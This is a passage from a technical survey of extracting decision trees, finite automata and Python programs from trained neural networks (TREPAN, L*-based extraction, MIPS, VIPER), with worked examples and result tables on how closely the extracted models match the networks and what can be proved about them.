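| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.19 |
| x₃ | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0 |
| at least 1 of (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 | 1 |

The search starts with x₁ and adds x₂, which raises the gain from 0.19 to 0.31. It then adds x₃ and raises M to two, and the resulting test matches the unit exactly. A tree that tests one feature at each node needs five tests to represent the same function.

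### Accuracy and fidelity of the trees

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks with two classes each: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences), finding protein-coding regions in DNA (20,000 examples) and predicting the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes (435 members). The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units, and the trees at most 15 questions. For comparison, the standard program C4.5 learned trees from the data alone. All scores are percentages on examples held back from training:

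| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | about 90 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | about 40 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | about 58 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | about 83 |

The last column can be calculated from the others because, with two classes, a tree and a network that are both wrong must give the same answer. The trees for heart disease and voting reproduce most of their networks' errors, whereas Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules reproduced fewer than a third. The promoter tree reproduces fewer than half of its network's errors.

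TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference was not significant for promoters. They were also smaller, especially for protein coding, where TREPAN's tree had 10 questions with 36 conditions in all and C4.5's had 155 single-condition questions. Craven chose tasks where networks beat decision trees, which somewhat favours the method.

The fidelities are less impressive than they look. On protein coding, C4.5's tree, which was learned without the network, is right 90.3 per cent of the time and the network 94.1 per cent, so the two must agree on at least 84.4 per cent of examples. TREPAN's fidelity of 92.4 per cent should be judged against that baseline. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in networks that predict numbers. Simple models fitted to a network's outputs could match them closely and still miss what made the network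 better than simpler models. Several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Craven's later version examined at least 10,000 inputs per node and allowed 31 questions. Its fidelity on six tasks ranged from 89.1 to 96.8 per cent. A larger tree did not always help. For a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, a tree with one question agreed with the network on "up" or "down" nearly 80 per cent of the time, and further questions hardly improved this. Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so its answer switched between "up" and "down" in many places.

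### Proving a rule for a whole region

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* covers untried inputs by reasoning about ranges of values, as the previous section showed for a single output unit. Its method, validity interval analysis, tries to prove a rule by assuming that the rule fails somewhere and looking for a contradiction. It limits the inputs to the ranges that the rule covers and the output to the range that would break the rule. It then works forwards through the layers, calculating the lowest and highest value each unit can take, and backwards, excluding values that could not lead to the assumed output. Each calculation is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The passes repeat until some range is empty, which proves the rule, or until the ranges stop shrinking, which leaves the rule unproven.

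For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, let two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x, and let the output be h₁ + h₂. We want to prove the rule that the output stays below 1.5. Working only forwards from the input, we find that each hidden unit can reach 1, so the output might reach 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the rule. Suppose instead that the output is at least 1.5. Since neither unit exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.5, which is possible only at x = 0.5. The output there is 1, which contradicts the assumption, so the rule holds for every x between 0 and 1.

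With three hidden units the method can get stuck. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

```
h1 = x1
h2 = x2
h3 = 1 - (x1 + x2)/2
output = (h1 + h2)/2 + h3
```

The output is always exactly 1. If we assume that it is at least 1.5, the analysis gives h₃ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. But x₁ and x₂ can each still be anything from 0 to 1, so the separate ranges stop shrinking and the analysis fails to prove the true rule. Thrun acknowledges that handling each layer separately makes the ranges too wide.

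His main experiment used a network that computes the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The rules state which joint settings keep the tip clear of the table. One rule with only two conditions covers 17.1 per cent of all settings. Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe cover much less:

| Rules extracted | Share of joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
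| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule is proved for the network, so whether the real arm clears the table also depends on how accurate the network is.

Thrun suggests taking rules from a decision-tree learner and checking them with interval analysis. Each leaf of an extracted tree is such a rule, so if every leaf passed, the tree and the network would agree on every input. Some leaves of TREPAN's trees would fail, since the trees disagree with their networks on 4 to 14 per cent of test examples, but any leaf that passed would match the network throughout its region. Craven considered querying whole regions instead of single inputs, but decided against it, partly because single queries take less computation.

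Checking whether two models agree exactly can be hard even when both are symbolic. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that it is NP-hard to decide whether one decision tree computes the same function as a given collection of voting trees.

### Dependence on the sampling distribution

Craven measured the effect of sampling by changing one part of TREPAN at a time. Drawing inputs uniformly instead of from a model of the data lowered fidelity on three of six tasks. The drop was largest for a set of 20 networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines. On that task, TREPAN did considerably better with no generated inputs.

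Craven attributes this to features that depend on one another, because TREPAN draws each feature separately. If two features are each on half the time and always match in real data, drawing them separately makes them differ in half the queries. The tree then uses questions on cases that never occur. To reduce the problem, TREPAN models the inputs again at lower nodes, but this made almost no difference on any of the six tasks.

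Craven suggests instead querying the network on real inputs that nobody has labelled, such as uncharacterised DNA sequences or a robot's sensor logs, and using its answers as the labels. These inputs seldom include rare cases, so someone who wants to verify a rare case has to deliberately sample inputs near that case.

An average fidelity score also doesn't show where the tree is unreliable. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, gives a separate fidelity estimate for each leaf. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) keeps the teacher, a language model that supervises another system, available while the tree is in use. The tree grows deeper only where the teacher contradicts an existing rule. Once the teacher has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, the tree can apply it without consulting the teacher, and the remaining cases go back to the teacher. This limits the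 damage from a bad rule, but a proof about the tree would not cover the cases sent to the teacher.

### Unstable and oversized trees

Different samples can produce different trees that compute the same function. In the 16-input example above, x₁, x₂ and x₃ have exactly the same gain, but in a random sample one of them will usually come out slightly ahead by chance. A program restricted to single-feature tests will put that feature at the top of the tree. M-of-N tests remove the difference here, because all three starting points lead to "at least 2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃)".

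When the trees are only approximate, their answers can differ as well. If two trees each agree with a network on 94 per cent of inputs, they may disagree with each other on as many as 12 per cent. A larger sample reduces this variation, but exact ties are still broken by chance. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list "consistency" among the standard quality measures, meaning how far the extracted rules' predictions stay the same when the network is trained again. By that measure, two trees with different questions and identical answers are perfectly consistent. That is adequate for verification, where any tree will do if someone can prove how closely it matches the network, but not for a reader who assumes that the top question tests whatever most affects the network's output.

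Large trees are harder to avoid. A single unit that outputs "yes" when x₁ > x₂ has a diagonal boundary, which a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate with steps. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tree divides the square into vertical strips, 99 per cent fidelity takes 50 leaves, 99.9 per cent takes 500, and no finite number gives 100 per cent.

Deeper networks make this worse. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, list complex trees as the main drawback of the approach. Recent trees for controllers show the trade-off between size and agreement with the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, report a tree with 100 leaves that agrees with the network's preferred action only 78.3 per cent of the time. The trees in *Formal Verification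 of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 questions at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A tree with 4,200 questions is too large for a person to read, but a proof tool can check its leaves one by one.

Another option is to change the type of split the tree uses. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fits small trees to a network's behaviour around a single input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers, while trees with soft splits, which blend their branches instead of choosing one, stayed much closer to the network's behaviour. Blending makes verification harder, because an input no longer ends at one leaf with one rule.

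### Inputs that make poor questions

Images combine several of these difficulties. If a program chooses each pixel's value independently, the result looks like noise, and the network's answers to noise are a poor guide to its answers to photographs. Testing a single pixel is also fragile, because moving a handwritten digit slightly to the left changes the value at that pixel and can send the same digit down a different branch.

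The usual response is to give the tree better features. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) shows how much this can help in deciding whether a polynomial's roots are real or complex. For quadratics ax² + bx + c, the neural networks reached 99.3 per cent accuracy from the raw coefficients. A decision tree given only the ratio b²/ac classified every test case correctly, using a threshold near 4, the value that theory predicts. But someone had to know that this ratio was the right feature, and for most image tasks nobody knows an equivalent feature.

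The cubic case also shows why such a tree still needs a proof. The tree learned a threshold of 3.999 for a similar ratio, where the exact value is 4, and scored 100 per cent on the test set. It misclassifies any cubic whose ratio lies between 3.999 and 4, but the test set contained none.

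## Finite automata and code from recurrent networks

A test set leaves even more untested for recurrent networks, because their inputs have no fixed length and there is always a longer string to try. The model usually extracted from such a network is a finite automaton, whose transition table determines its output for strings of every length.

### Hidden states as automaton states

A recurrent network updates its hidden state at each symbol, much as an automaton moves to its next state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) note in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that the network is therefore already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. The hidden states often form clusters. Weiss (2021) cites a 1989 finding by Cleeremans and colleagues that when a simple recurrent network learns a regular language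 (a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises), these clusters resemble the automaton's states.

A network with a single hidden number shows the resemblance. It starts at h = 0, and for each symbol x (0 or 1) it replaces h by

0.25 + 0.5·|h − x|.

Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. The network outputs "even" if h ends below 0.5 and "odd" otherwise. Reading either bit halves the distance between h and 0.5, and reading a 1 also moves h to the other side of 0.5. So h is below 0.5 exactly when the number of 1s so far is even. The network therefore gives the same output as the two-state EVEN/ODD automaton on strings of every length, even though h never takes the same value twice.

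That proof assumes exact arithmetic. With 64-bit numbers, h rounds to 0.5 after about fifty symbols, and from then on the network outputs "odd" whatever symbols follow.

### Cutting the hidden space into cells

Omlin and Giles described an early extraction method in 1996:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into cells. Each cell is a candidate state.
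2. Start from the cell that contains the initial hidden state.
3. For each new cell, take the first hidden state that landed in it. Record the network's answer there, feed in each possible symbol and record which cell comes next.
4. Stop when no new cells appear, then minimise the automaton by merging states that no further input can tell apart.

With q = 4, the parity network gives this table:

| Cell | First hidden state | Answer | On 0 | On 1 |
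|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 to 0.25) | 0 | even | B | D |
| B (0.25 to 0.5) | 0.25 | even | B | C |
| C (0.5 to 0.75) | 0.625 | odd | C | B |
| D (0.75 to 1) | 0.75 | odd | C | B |

Minimising merges A with B and C with D, which leaves the EVEN/ODD automaton. The method fails with q = 3 because the middle cell then runs from 0.33 to 0.67 and contains both 0.625 (odd) and 0.375 (even). The method keeps only the first of these values, labels the whole cell "odd" and finds no transition out of it. The extracted automaton therefore answers "odd" for the string 11, and the procedure does not detect the mistake.

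The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of hidden values. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with 8 hidden values, which give 256 cells at q = 2, but 50 hidden values would give about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried q = 2 on their own networks, they could not extract a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and hardly any strings of length 1,000 stayed within the explored part. Other researchers clustered the hidden states instead, but they also had to choose how finely to divide the space before extraction.

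### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

L\* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string, each column for a suffix to add to it, and the entry is the answer for the two joined together. The upper rows are candidate states, and the lower rows extend them by one symbol. For parity, L\* starts with the empty string as the only upper row and no suffix except the empty one. It queries the empty string (yes, since zero is even), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). The row for 1 matches no upper row, so L\* moves it up and queries its extensions, 10 and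 11:

| Part of table | String | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes |
| Upper | 1 | no |
| Lower | 0 | yes |
| Lower | 10 | no |
| Lower | 11 | yes |

Every lower row now matches an upper one, so the table is "closed". It must also be "consistent", which means that upper rows that match still match after any further symbol. This table is consistent because no two upper rows match. L\* can then build an automaton from the table, with "yes" as the state EVEN and "no" as the state ODD. The row for 10 shows that ODD stays ODD on a 0, and the row for 11 shows that it returns to EVEN on a 1. The whole process took five membership queries.

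L\* learns parity without a counterexample, but most languages require one. An example is the language of strings whose number of 1s is a multiple of three. The same five strings give yes, no, yes, no, no, and L\* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects everything after the first 1. The teacher returns 111, which the automaton wrongly rejects. L\* derives a new suffix, "1", from this counterexample and adds a column for it. The strings 1 and 11 previously had the same row, but the new column distinguishes them because 111 is in the language and 11 is not. The automaton now has three states, which is the correct number.

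*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) states that if the teacher answers every query according to some regular language, L\* returns the smallest automaton for that language in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. A trained network can easily answer a membership query, because this only requires running it on the string. Equivalence queries have to be approximated, because the network can't be run on every string.

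### Using hidden states to find counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries with a second automaton, built from cells of hidden states as in Omlin and Giles's method. They call it an abstraction of the network. It starts with all hidden states in one cell. A breadth-first search then follows the abstraction and L\*'s proposed automaton in parallel, pairing each cell with the proposed state that the same string reaches. Two kinds of conflict can stop the search:

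- The network and the proposed automaton give different answers for a string. That string is a counterexample, and L\* resumes with it.
- One cell pairs up with two different states of the proposed automaton. L\* only proposes automata without redundant states, so some suffix separates the two. The method adds this suffix to the strings that led to the cell and runs the results through the network. If the network contradicts the automaton on any of them, that is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell contains hidden states that behave differently, and the method splits it.

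In the parity network, the search starts with a single cell, which it pairs with EVEN. The string 0 leads to h = 0.25, and the proposed automaton stays in EVEN. The string 1 leads to h = 0.75, which is in the same cell, but the automaton moves to ODD. The empty suffix separates these two states, and the network agrees with the automaton on both strings, so the error is in the cell, which must be split. If the split falls at 0.5, halfway between 0.25 and 0.75, the search restarts, places h = 0.625 with ODD and h = 0.375 with EVEN, meets no further conflict and accepts the automaton.

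The method makes each split by fitting a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups by as wide a margin as it can. Each split adds one cell, regardless of the number of hidden units. The exception is the first split, which cuts along up to ten dimensions at once because the method can accept a wrong automaton too early if the abstraction is coarse.

Every counterexample is real, since the network has classified it, and every state of the final automaton reflects a difference that the network makes between actual strings. But the search accepts an automaton when it agrees with the abstraction, and Weiss and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that the network agrees too. In the parity example, the search looked at five values of h. It would accept the same automaton for the 64-bit version of the network, which stops working after about fifty symbols.

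### Small automata and misclassified strings

The experiments used GRUs and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network. The easiest tests were the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of languages over 0 and 1 whose automata have at most five states. The method recovered each of the seven in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks, with hidden sizes from 50 to 500, on randomly generated languages with 5 or 10 states and 3 or 5 symbols. Within a 30-second limit, 36 of the 54 extractions produced an automaton for exactly the language the network had trained on. Most of the others ran out of time, often with an automaton that agreed with the network on more than 99.9 per cent of sampled strings, even at length 1,000. A few of these automata had over 100 states for a language that needs 5 or 10. In one case the method stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton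 that matched its network poorly.

The more revealing results came from three networks that had reached 100 per cent accuracy on both their training strings (20,000 to 40,000) and 2,000 test strings:

| Task | A string the network wrongly accepts | Last automaton within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | `25.net` | 134 states, close to random on the training strings |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | `aca11` | 118 states, over 99.9% fidelity |
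| Bracketed lists without nesting | `[[,]` | 441 states, 100% fidelity on all samples |

The email network accepts an address without an @ sign. L\* found one in a few seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. On the digit task, L\* proposed the correct automaton for the task after 9.5 seconds, and the method took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample `aca11`, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. With a one-minute time limit, it would have returned the task's automaton even though the network behaves differently.

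These large automata are hard to read, but each state reflects a real difference in the network's answers. The 441 states extracted for a list format that needs only a handful therefore show that the network learned something far more complicated than the task.

### Languages that no automaton recognises

Some networks have no finite automaton that matches them. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. A correct recogniser has to remember how many parentheses are still open, which has no limit, so no finite automaton can recognise this language.

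L\* produced a series of approximate automata, each correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample, `(())`, then `((()))` and so on, raised that depth. After 400 seconds the automata handled depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, which had nesting depths of up to 11. When random sampling replaced the abstraction, L\* reached only depth 2 or 3, and fidelity was 87 per cent for the GRU and 94 per cent for the LSTM. Near the end, the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, so the GRU had not learned the language either.

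A person who sees such a series can guess the general rule, but no automaton in it represents that rule. Each automaton is also wrong beyond some nesting depth, so a proof about it does not apply to the network's behavior on more deeply nested strings.

### Probably approximately correct automata

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) gave up the targeted search for counterexamples to get a measurable guarantee. They used a variant of L\*, also proposed by Angluin, in which the teacher answers an equivalence query by comparing the automaton with the network on random strings. The method is purely pedagogical because it doesn't use the hidden states.

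The guarantee has two parameters. An automaton is approximately correct if it disagrees with the network on a random string with probability less than ε. The algorithm is probably right if its result has this property with probability at least 1 − δ. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box*, gives the number of random strings for the i-th equivalence query as

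rᵢ = (i·ln 2 − ln δ) / ε, rounded up.

To see why this is enough, suppose the automaton disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings. The chance that r random strings all miss the disagreements is less than (1 − ε)ʳ, which is below e^(−εr). The formula makes that bound at most δ/2ⁱ, and adding these chances over all the queries gives at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query needs 74 strings and the tenth needs 199.

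L\* may never finish, because the network's language need not be regular. Mayr therefore limits the number of states and the length of the queries. If a run reaches a limit, the last automaton has failed its test, but the number of failures can still be used to bound its disagreement with the network. For example, if the two disagreed on 3 of 199 strings, Mayr's formula supports a claim of less than 8.7 per cent disagreement instead of less than 5 per cent, at the same confidence.

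In one of Mayr's experiments, an LSTM had learned its task badly and misclassified 43 per cent of test strings. Twenty extractions, each limited to about ten states, produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states. Each automaton disagreed with the network on less than 5 per cent of test strings, so all six were faithful to a nearly useless network. A reader given only one of them would not know that the other five fit about as well.

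Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, would class this as a statistical guarantee, an error bound for cases where a mathematical proof is too hard. It applies to strings drawn from the same distribution as the test strings, but guarantees nothing about any particular string. It can therefore be almost worthless when that distribution rarely produces the strings that matter. In the email task, for example, fewer than one in 800,000 random ten-character strings over the 38 symbols ends in one of the permitted ways, such as ".com" or ".net". An automaton that rejects everything therefore agrees with a correct email recogniser on more than 99.999 per cent of these strings, and would pass almost any random test. Drawing half the test strings from real addresses would expose it, but the tester has to know beforehand which strings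 matter.

The sampling can also target a specification directly. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) learn an automaton only for the strings that the network accepts and the specification forbids.

### Moore machines from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it carries from one symbol to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the final step in place of the hidden state that extraction by cells relies on. They argue that if a transformer recognises a regular language, these activations have to encode the state that the automaton would be in after reading the whole string. The transformer computes this state from all the symbols at once instead of updating it after each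 symbol. In the same year, Zhang, Wei and Sun had trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted an automaton from the imitation. Adriaensen and Maene consider the imitation redundant, and object that it ties the automaton to the recurrent network's hidden states rather than to the transformer.

L\* can extract Moore machines, which are automata whose states can carry any label instead of just "accept" or "reject". The algorithm needs little change, since the entries in the observation table become labels. A Moore machine can describe a transformer that predicts, for example, which symbols may come next.

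The transformers were tiny, with one layer and a residual stream of 16 numbers. Each trained on 10,000 strings of length 32, with the automaton's state as the label at every position. The tests used strings of length 100 and counted only the last ten positions. These are averages over three transformers per language:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's fidelity | Target machine recovered |
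|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced pairs, depth at most 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Moves on a row of three squares | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| First symbol is 1 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

Successful extractions usually took less than a third of a second. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language, and the table supports this. The parity row shows that the method can also find the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language. The transformers tracked parity only on strings shorter than those in training and were no better than chance at length 100. In two of three cases the method still accepted the perfect parity automaton, because its search covered only short strings.

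The method was better at diagnosing flaws in training. Many automata have a "garbage state", which they enter once a string can no longer become valid, such as after the first 0 in the language of only 1s. When transformers were trained only on correct strings, the method extracted small machines for three languages that were identical to the target automata except for the missing garbage state. For "only 1s", fidelity was 100 per cent and the transformer's accuracy on the last ten positions was zero.

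Sequence accuracy, a common score, would have hidden this. It treats a string as rejected as soon as the model marks one symbol as invalid, so the model's later predictions have no effect. A transformer can therefore score 100 per cent without having learned the garbage state.

Networks that predict the next symbol usually output probabilities, and Weiss lists several methods for extracting weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) is related work on automata that assign probabilities to strings. *DeepDFA* (2024) trains a recurrent model designed as a softened automaton, so that people can interpret it after training without extracting an automaton from an ordinary network.

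### From hidden states to Python

A finite automaton has to list its states one by one, while a program can describe a state with variables and give a formula for updating each. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, which trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and automatically converts it into a short Python program.

MIPS searches for the simplest network that solves the task. Candidates vary in the size of the hidden state and in the width and depth of two small networks, one that updates the hidden state and one that produces the output. These five numbers allow about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks by simplicity. It trains five networks for each combination it tries, moving towards more complex ones in growing steps until a network reaches 100 per cent test accuracy. It then searches backwards for a simpler network that also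 does.

A trained network's weights look random partly because many sets of weights compute the same function. If a matrix transforms every hidden state, suitable changes to the weights can cancel its effect on the output. MIPS uses this freedom to make as many weights as possible equal to zero or one, then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, the program extracted without this step is hard to follow, with five variables and constants such as 190, 480 and 472. With this step, the program stores the last five inputs and returns a + b + c + d + e.

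MIPS converts a network's hidden states into bits or integers. It first records the hidden states that occur on the training examples. If they form four tight clusters, they may represent two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For integers, it looks for a regular grid. For example, the one-dimensional hidden states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so each equals 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the program can store only k.

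The network is now a set of lookup tables over bits or integers, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it can always write a formula that lists the input combinations that give 1, but it looks for a shorter one. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, then every expression of up to six symbols. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

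For parity, the network needs a single hidden number, and the program comes out as

```
a = 0
for b in bits:
    a = a ^ b      # 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1
    output a
```

This is the EVEN/ODD automaton with `a` as its state. MIPS sometimes produces programs that are more complicated than necessary. For the logical AND of two inputs, it produced a program with two bits of memory and a six-part condition, although the answer depends only on the current pair of inputs.

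### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, such as adding numbers, recalling earlier inputs and simulating simple physics. They had already discarded every task on which no network reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the remaining failures come from extraction, not training. MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. A small increase in difficulty could make it fail. It succeeded on addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, on the parity of the last three bits but not the last four, and on running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

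For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, three attempts at each of the same tasks. It solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. This result is from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models. The researchers only wanted to know whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model missed, and stressed that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better overall.

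Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways in which MIPS fails. Sometimes the hidden states almost form a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few of them at the wrong integer. The lookup table then has a few wrong entries, and no short formula fits it exactly. This happened when the task was to subtract the absolute value of one number from that of another. In other cases the network computes with continuous quantities, so there is no grid to find. MIPS failed for this reason on the tasks of finding the most frequent number so far. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding floating-point variables, and they also hope to extend the method to transformers. The Discrete Transformer, a later network built to be read as a program, has a similar aim.

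### The binary-addition proof

The program for binary addition reads two strings of bits, lowest digit first. With its variables renamed, it amounts to

```
carry = 0
for s, t in pairs of bits:
    digit = carry ^ s ^ t
    carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1 else 0
    output digit
```

This is the method children learn at school, and engineers call the circuit version a ripple-carry adder. The network learned it from examples alone. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry.

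Michaud and colleagues then proved the program correct with Dafny, a programming language with an automated prover that checks code against specifications written alongside it. They translated the Python program into Dafny by hand and added statements of what holds at each iteration of the loop. Dafny verified that the result always equals ordinary ten-bit addition, with any carry out of the last position dropped.

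The paper says that the adder is correct for any binary numbers, but the Dafny code fixes the length at ten bits. A short argument shows that the program is correct at any length. At each step, the carry and the two input bits, s and t, add up to 0, 1, 2 or 3. The digit is 1 when this sum is odd, and the new carry is 1 when it is at least 2, so carry + s + t always equals digit + 2 × new carry. Each step is therefore correct, and so is the whole sum.

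Neither proof is about the network. MIPS rounds weights and replaces hidden states with bits to produce the program, and it checks the result only on examples. Running the network on every pair of ten-bit strings would have shown whether it adds ten-bit numbers correctly, without any extraction. This was feasible, because there are only 1,048,576 such pairs, 16 times the number in one of MIPS's test batches. It soon becomes impossible for longer strings, because two 40-bit strings allow about 10²⁴ combinations.

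## Turning learned controllers into trees and programs that can be proved safe

A network that steers a car or balances a pole affects its own later inputs with each action, unlike an adder, whose answer to one sum has no effect on which sum comes next.

A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart and the angle and turning speed of a pole hinged on top of it. An action is what the controller does next, such as pushing the cart left or right, and a policy is a function that gives an action for every state. Reinforcement learning trains a network as a policy by rewarding good results. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the Q-value of the action the policy takes in s.

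A controller is harder to copy than a classifier because its actions affect which states it sees next. Suppose a tree agrees with a driving network on 99 per cent of the states that the network visits. If the tree's errors are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of choosing a different action at least once in 200 steps. That action may put the car closer to the verge than the network ever drove. The training data then contain no examples from that position, so further errors become more likely and the car drifts further from the states the network visited.

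### Training a tree on the states it reaches

The usual remedy is to run the copy and label the states it reaches with the original's actions. Ross and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind, DAGGER, in 2011. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to decision trees. Like TREPAN, their algorithm VIPER fits a tree to a network's answers, but it gets its queries from runs of the tree:

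1. Run the network in its environment and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong action costs more.
3. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard tree-learning program.
4. Run the tree, label every state it reaches with the network's action for that state, and add these pairs to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the best tree.

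The weight of a state in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the difference between the network's action and the worst one available. If the pole is nearly upright, the Q-values for left and right might be 100 and 98, which gives a weight of 2. If it is about to fall, they might be 100 and 5, and the weight is 95. VIPER then draws the second state 47.5 times as often as the first. Some networks output only a probability for each action. For these, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities as Q-values.

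The weights matter because counting disagreements, as fidelity does, can rank a worse policy higher. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor. Say it has ten squares on each side of the start. A door on the ninth square to the left leads to a reward of 33, the right-hand end gives 32.5 and the left-hand end gives nothing. The best policy walks left and takes the door. Here is how two simple copies compare with it:

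| Policy | Squares visited where it disagrees | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 11 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 of 11 | 32.5 |

The "always left" policy has a fidelity of 91 per cent but misses the door. Measuring the reward lost at each disagreement ranks the two policies correctly.

VIPER's weights only approximate that measure, because they are based on the worst possible action instead of the one the tree takes. In this corridor, trying a door where there is none ends the game, so every square between the two ends has a weight of 33. The weighted count would therefore still favour "always left".

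Bastani and colleagues also prove a performance bound. With high probability, after enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

copy's reward ≥ network's reward − T·ε − c,

where T is the number of steps and c grows at most very slowly with T. The quantity ε is the lowest average weighted disagreement that any allowed copy achieves on the states visited during training. The corresponding bound for DAGGER multiplies T·ε by the most that one wrong action can cost, and this may itself grow with T. VIPER's ε already includes such costs, so the improvement depends on getting the critical states right.

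The bound applies to Q-DAGGER, a more general algorithm of which VIPER is a heuristic version. The proof of the bound requires a convex loss function, which tree learning lacks, so it does not strictly cover trees. Even a policy with a high average reward can fail badly on rare occasions, so safety needs a separate proof.

### Three proofs about trees

The first case study was the Atari game Pong. The network played from images and won every point. VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes that also won every point, using a short list of numbers such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues checked the tree's robustness because, without a mathematical model of the game, they could not prove that it always wins. They measured how far all the numbers in a state could change at once before the tree's action might change, by computing the distance to the nearest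 leaf with a different action. For five random states, this took under three seconds each and gave safe margins from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, a tool that verifies networks directly, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states on a comparable network and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

For the second study, they built a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the rules are fully known. They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. This follows if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position. The ball's motion and the tree both consist of linear formulas with conditions, so the claim can be written as one large logical formula. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then searched for values that would make the claim false.

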